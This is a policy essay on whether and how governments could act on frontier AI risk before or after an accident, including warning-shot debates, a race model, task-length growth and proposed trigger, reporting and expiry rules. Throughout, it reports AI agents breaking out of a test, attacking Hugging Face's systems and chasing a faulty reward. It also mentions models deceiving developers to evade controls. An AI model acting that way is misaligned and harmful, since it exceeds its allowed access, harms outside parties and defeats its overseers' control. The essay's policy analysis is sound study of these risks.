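By early December, no government appears to have gained a new power to stop a frontier model because of the 2026 incidents. The EU's AI Office has been able to restrict models since August, but legislators had set that date two years earlier. Illinois signed its audit law before the break-in became public. The California laws are the most likely to have been a response to the incidents, since the governor signed them afterwards. But they set up a way of approving auditors, and the bills were probably under way before July, because California's legislature normally requires members to introduce bills by February.

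The US government acted faster on chip exports. In November a scandal over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, drew attention to the sale of its chips to Chinese companies. Within weeks the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in its export controls and restricted seven Asian companies. Congress may pass further limits on chip exports before it passes any law on the safety of models. Officials already had the legal authority to control exports, and many Republicans who resist safety rules support tougher limits on China.

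By early December, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it was too early to conclude that the break-in would not lead to a law. Congress took seventeen months to pass a law in response to the Exxon Valdez oil spill. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about a month after WorldCom admitted misstating its earnings, but both chambers already had bills well advanced. None of the main frontier AI bills was that far along at the time of the break-in.

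## If dangerous AI arrives before a persuasive accident

An accident worse than the Hugging Face break-in might persuade governments to take new powers over frontier models. But an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe could arrive before any accident frightens governments into acting.

### Will a warning come first?

Mengesha writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many researchers think costly safety rules will become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. Optimists expect such incidents to happen soon enough. AI companies replace their models often, and each model is good at some tasks and bad at others, so a model skilled enough to do damage may be too clumsy to hide it or make it permanent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description, since their attack was skilled but could not have raised their scores.

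Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt frontier AI development, doubt that a clear warning will come. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster people survived would come from a weaker system, so they could easily draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might reply that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. People may also get used to small AI escapes and not be alarmed when each is slightly more competent than the last.

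They add that AI companies are badly placed to learn from accidents. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model caused it. The July investigations went further, identifying the failed isolation and the impossible tasks, but they did not establish why the models would attack another company.

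Other campaigners believe that politicians could act without an accident once they understood the danger. Unsafe mines and medicines rarely threatened lawmakers, but an AI catastrophe might kill them too. Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill argue partly along these lines. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* quotes Bernie Sanders as saying that the companies' own leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent, although scientists had already measured damage to the ozone layer when it was agreed. Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging one, since several governments that understood their power early responded by trying to build them.

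Waiting until the danger is clearer before passing binding rules makes sense only if the first serious accident is likely to be survivable. Supporters of waiting argue that lawmakers who act too early won't know what to regulate, a problem Collingridge described. Some also fear losing ground abroad. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead.

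### What people concluded from the break-in

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and promised stricter isolation and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the break-in should make people take loss of control seriously. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argues that it proves companies cannot be left to manage such risks voluntarily.

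Three state legislators who wrote the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois also called it a warning shot. But they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they asked AI companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they did not see such an agreement as a replacement for legislation.

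Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue". In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she attributed the models' behavior to faulty reward functions, the rules used to score a model's success, on a task OpenAI had given them. Her objection usefully corrects accounts that imply the agents wanted freedom. It is less reassuring about safety, because one form of the loss of control that researchers fear is an agent pursuing a badly specified goal through other people's computers.

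Parts of the industry concluded that defenders needed more AI. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models against the attackers, because the Trump administration had made both companies limit their models' cyber abilities, so Hugging Face used Chinese models instead. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington that week to push for the quick release of the company's latest model.

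Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted this kind of response. They had also predicted, wrongly, that people would shrug off a more competent escape. This one led to a Senate hearing and helped revive several bills. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observes that little about the hack was new and asks why it had such an effect. A likely reason is that it had a real victim outside the laboratory. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the test itself was normal, but models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

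### A race that a warning may not slow

A warning could convince everybody and still leave them racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, models two countries competing to deploy the first artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The country that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

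leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of a safe system, π is the chance that the system is safe, S is the follower's share of the benefits, and I is the leader's investment. D is the cost of a catastrophe to each country. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both lines. Setting the payoffs equal gives the value of V above which a country would rather lead than follow:

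V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D has cancelled out. According to Tan, the size of the possible catastrophe therefore has no effect on when the countries deploy.

Suppose π is 0.8, V is 25, I is 10, D is 100, and the follower gets nothing from a safe system. The leader's expected payoff is 20 − 20 − 10, or −10, and the follower's is −20. Both expect to lose, but each would rather lead than follow. If an accident convinces both countries that a catastrophe would be three times as bad, D rises to 300. The leader's payoff falls to −50 and the follower's to −60, so leading is still better by 10.

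A warning can speed up the race if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If a country believes its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance, deploying first has an added benefit of D × (0.8 − 0.7), where D is the damage a catastrophe would cause. The benefit is 10 when D is 100 and 30 when D is 300, so the worse a country expects a catastrophe to be, the more it wants to deploy before its rival.

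The result depends most on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. In the example, if both countries held back, each would get zero, which is better than −10, but the comparison between leading and following leaves this option out. A 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the choice before a race begins and found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan acknowledges this finding but thinks the race has already begun. If countries could credibly show each other that they were holding back, a higher D would again be a reason for restraint.

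The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that both countries would suffer equally. If the follower could expect half the benefits of a safe system, neither country would have a reason to rush. Tan considers only how a warning might change D, but an accident can also change beliefs about π. By his formula, lowering π from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the value at which a country would rather lead, from 12.5 to 25. People could learn more from the Hugging Face break-in about how poorly companies control their agents than about how bad a catastrophe would be, so it could have slowed a race even in this model. The effect would be small, however, if the prize were far larger than the investment.

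Tan allows that a warning could help if it led governments to change the payoffs. He suggests requiring developers to deposit money before deployment, which they would lose if the system lacked an independent safety certificate. Since only the leader would pay, this cost would not cancel out. Removing the problem entirely would require a deposit of 2D, which nobody could afford if D were the end of civilisation. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

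Josh Hawley proposed a simpler form of liability at the September hearing that Liu covered: "if you break it, you pay for it." This would also make the responsible developer pay, but only after the harm, when the company might be bankrupt or the courts might no longer exist.

The model is consistent with the earlier cases, in which disasters restrained companies mainly by prompting new laws. But a national law would bind only one of the two countries in the race, so the other would also need to accept limits.

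### How far AI could advance while a government responds

The time a government takes to respond matters more when the technology is changing quickly. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute put it at about four months.

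If the length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. Applied to three earlier responses, this gives:

| Response | Months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik to the opening of NASA | 12 | 8-fold | About 3-fold |
| Grand Canyon collision to a working FAA | 30 | About 180-fold | About 20-fold |
| ChatGPT to the EU's power to fine model providers | 44 | About 2,000-fold | About 80-fold |

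Suppose an accident involved a model able to complete one-hour tasks. If the government took as long to set up a new agency as the United States took to set up the FAA, and the faster trend continued, the agency would open when models could complete tasks of about 180 hours, or more than four working weeks. If the government already had the necessary powers and could use them within a month, models would by then be able to complete tasks only about 1.2 times as long as at the time of the accident.

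Task length does not measure danger, since a model that could answer a single question about a pathogen might be more dangerous than one that could do a month of bookkeeping. The trend may also slow if companies run short of computing power, or accelerate if AI takes over more of the research. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The calculation therefore shows how much delay could matter, but it does not predict what models will be able to do.

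### What governments can prepare

Drafting a bill in advance is the easiest way to save time, but its drafters may plan for the wrong accident. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the AI Kill Switch Act as following the hack, but the Act would probably not have applied to that hack. Drafters could find such gaps by testing a bill against several hypothetical accidents.

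Mengesha proposes a more formal version, a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. A company that failed to follow its plan could forfeit a bond. Comparing the plans could reveal, for instance, that a developer and a cloud provider each expected the other to shut a model down. Companies have reason to resist filing plans because doing so limits what they can decide later.

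Congress could also pass a law now, such as the FRONTIER Act, that gives officials emergency powers they can use only after finding a serious danger. China has started to include AI in its general emergency system. Zhang and colleagues note that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that official guidance sorts incidents into four levels of severity.

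Dormant powers avoid the delay of passing a law, but officials still have to learn of the emergency and be willing to act. In the 1970s American officials concluded that a public health law let them regulate every recombinant DNA laboratory, but they chose not to use that law. Shutting down an AI model that thousands of businesses relied on would probably be harder than regulating those laboratories.

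#### Triggers based on capability

The spaceflight law lets the FAA restrict a dangerous design only after an injury or a close call. A trigger clause for AI could instead take effect when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, before anyone uses it to do harm. Leading AI companies already publish policies that promise stronger safeguards when a model passes a set threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release.

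Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice define at least one level of capability that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will pass the highest level. If the estimates are honest, they could give regulators time to prepare.

Competition can weaken voluntary triggers. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's proposals would let a company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without those safeguards. A company that fears a careless rival might reasonably want this exception, but it would let the least careful developer set the standard. A legal trigger would remove that excuse for domestic competition, but not for foreign competition. Lawmakers would have to set the threshold carefully, because false alarms would create pressure to relax it and a threshold set too high would miss real dangers.

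The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack, so a trigger that depended on the result of that test would have come too late. The law would need to require secure testing conditions based on what developers expected a model to be able to do. The Shanghai framework recommends predicting a model's abilities before development begins, but such predictions can be wrong.

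#### Reporting before harm

Governments could learn about failures earlier by requiring companies to report them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases. It found that under the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 safety law, companies mostly don't have to report an incident until it has caused harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

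By contrast, governments must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Gomez and colleagues want similar automatic reporting for a few kinds of AI incident, including theft of model weights, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer losing control of a model. They also want regulators to consider related incidents together, since several small failures with the same cause may add up to a serious problem. Their exercise is better evidence of where reporting rules can fail than of how often they fail, because they tested criteria they had written themselves.

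The unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in May hurt nobody, so a rule that covered only harmful incidents would probably have missed it. SB 53 makes an exception to its harm requirement for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, which might have covered some of the agents' behaviour. Aviation investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, and similarly, a report under the EU code is not an admission of wrongdoing. Mandatory reporting should appeal even to people who want more evidence before regulating, because companies otherwise decide how much of that evidence the public sees.

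#### Giving advisers powers

Britain's AI Security Institute already employs people who can test frontier models. Parliament could give binding powers to the institute, or to a regulator that worked with it, much faster than a new agency could recruit staff. The FAA opened quickly because it took over an existing agency. But advisers can lose their staff or their jobs before a crisis creates support for strengthening them, as the American centre's troubles show. A government that planned to rely on them would need to protect their budget and draft the new powers in advance.

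### Rules written for older systems

Rules written early may fit later technology badly, as Britain's embryo law did with cloning and the EU's first AI proposal did with general-purpose models. An AI law could become outdated sooner than the embryo law did. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold between reviews held every two years, or about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months.

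A clause requiring regular review would force lawmakers or officials to look for outdated rules, but they could leave those rules unchanged. An expiry clause is stronger because a rule ends unless somebody renews it. However, opponents can then end a useful law by blocking its renewal, a risk Coffee identified in financial regulation.

Lawmakers could reduce that risk by letting only the technical thresholds expire and giving the regulator permanent power to inspect, demand reports and set new thresholds. They could also require a review whenever tests showed a large jump in capability. Companies would reasonably worry about giving a regulator so much discretion. A right of appeal would address part of that concern, as long as an appeal did not automatically suspend an emergency order.
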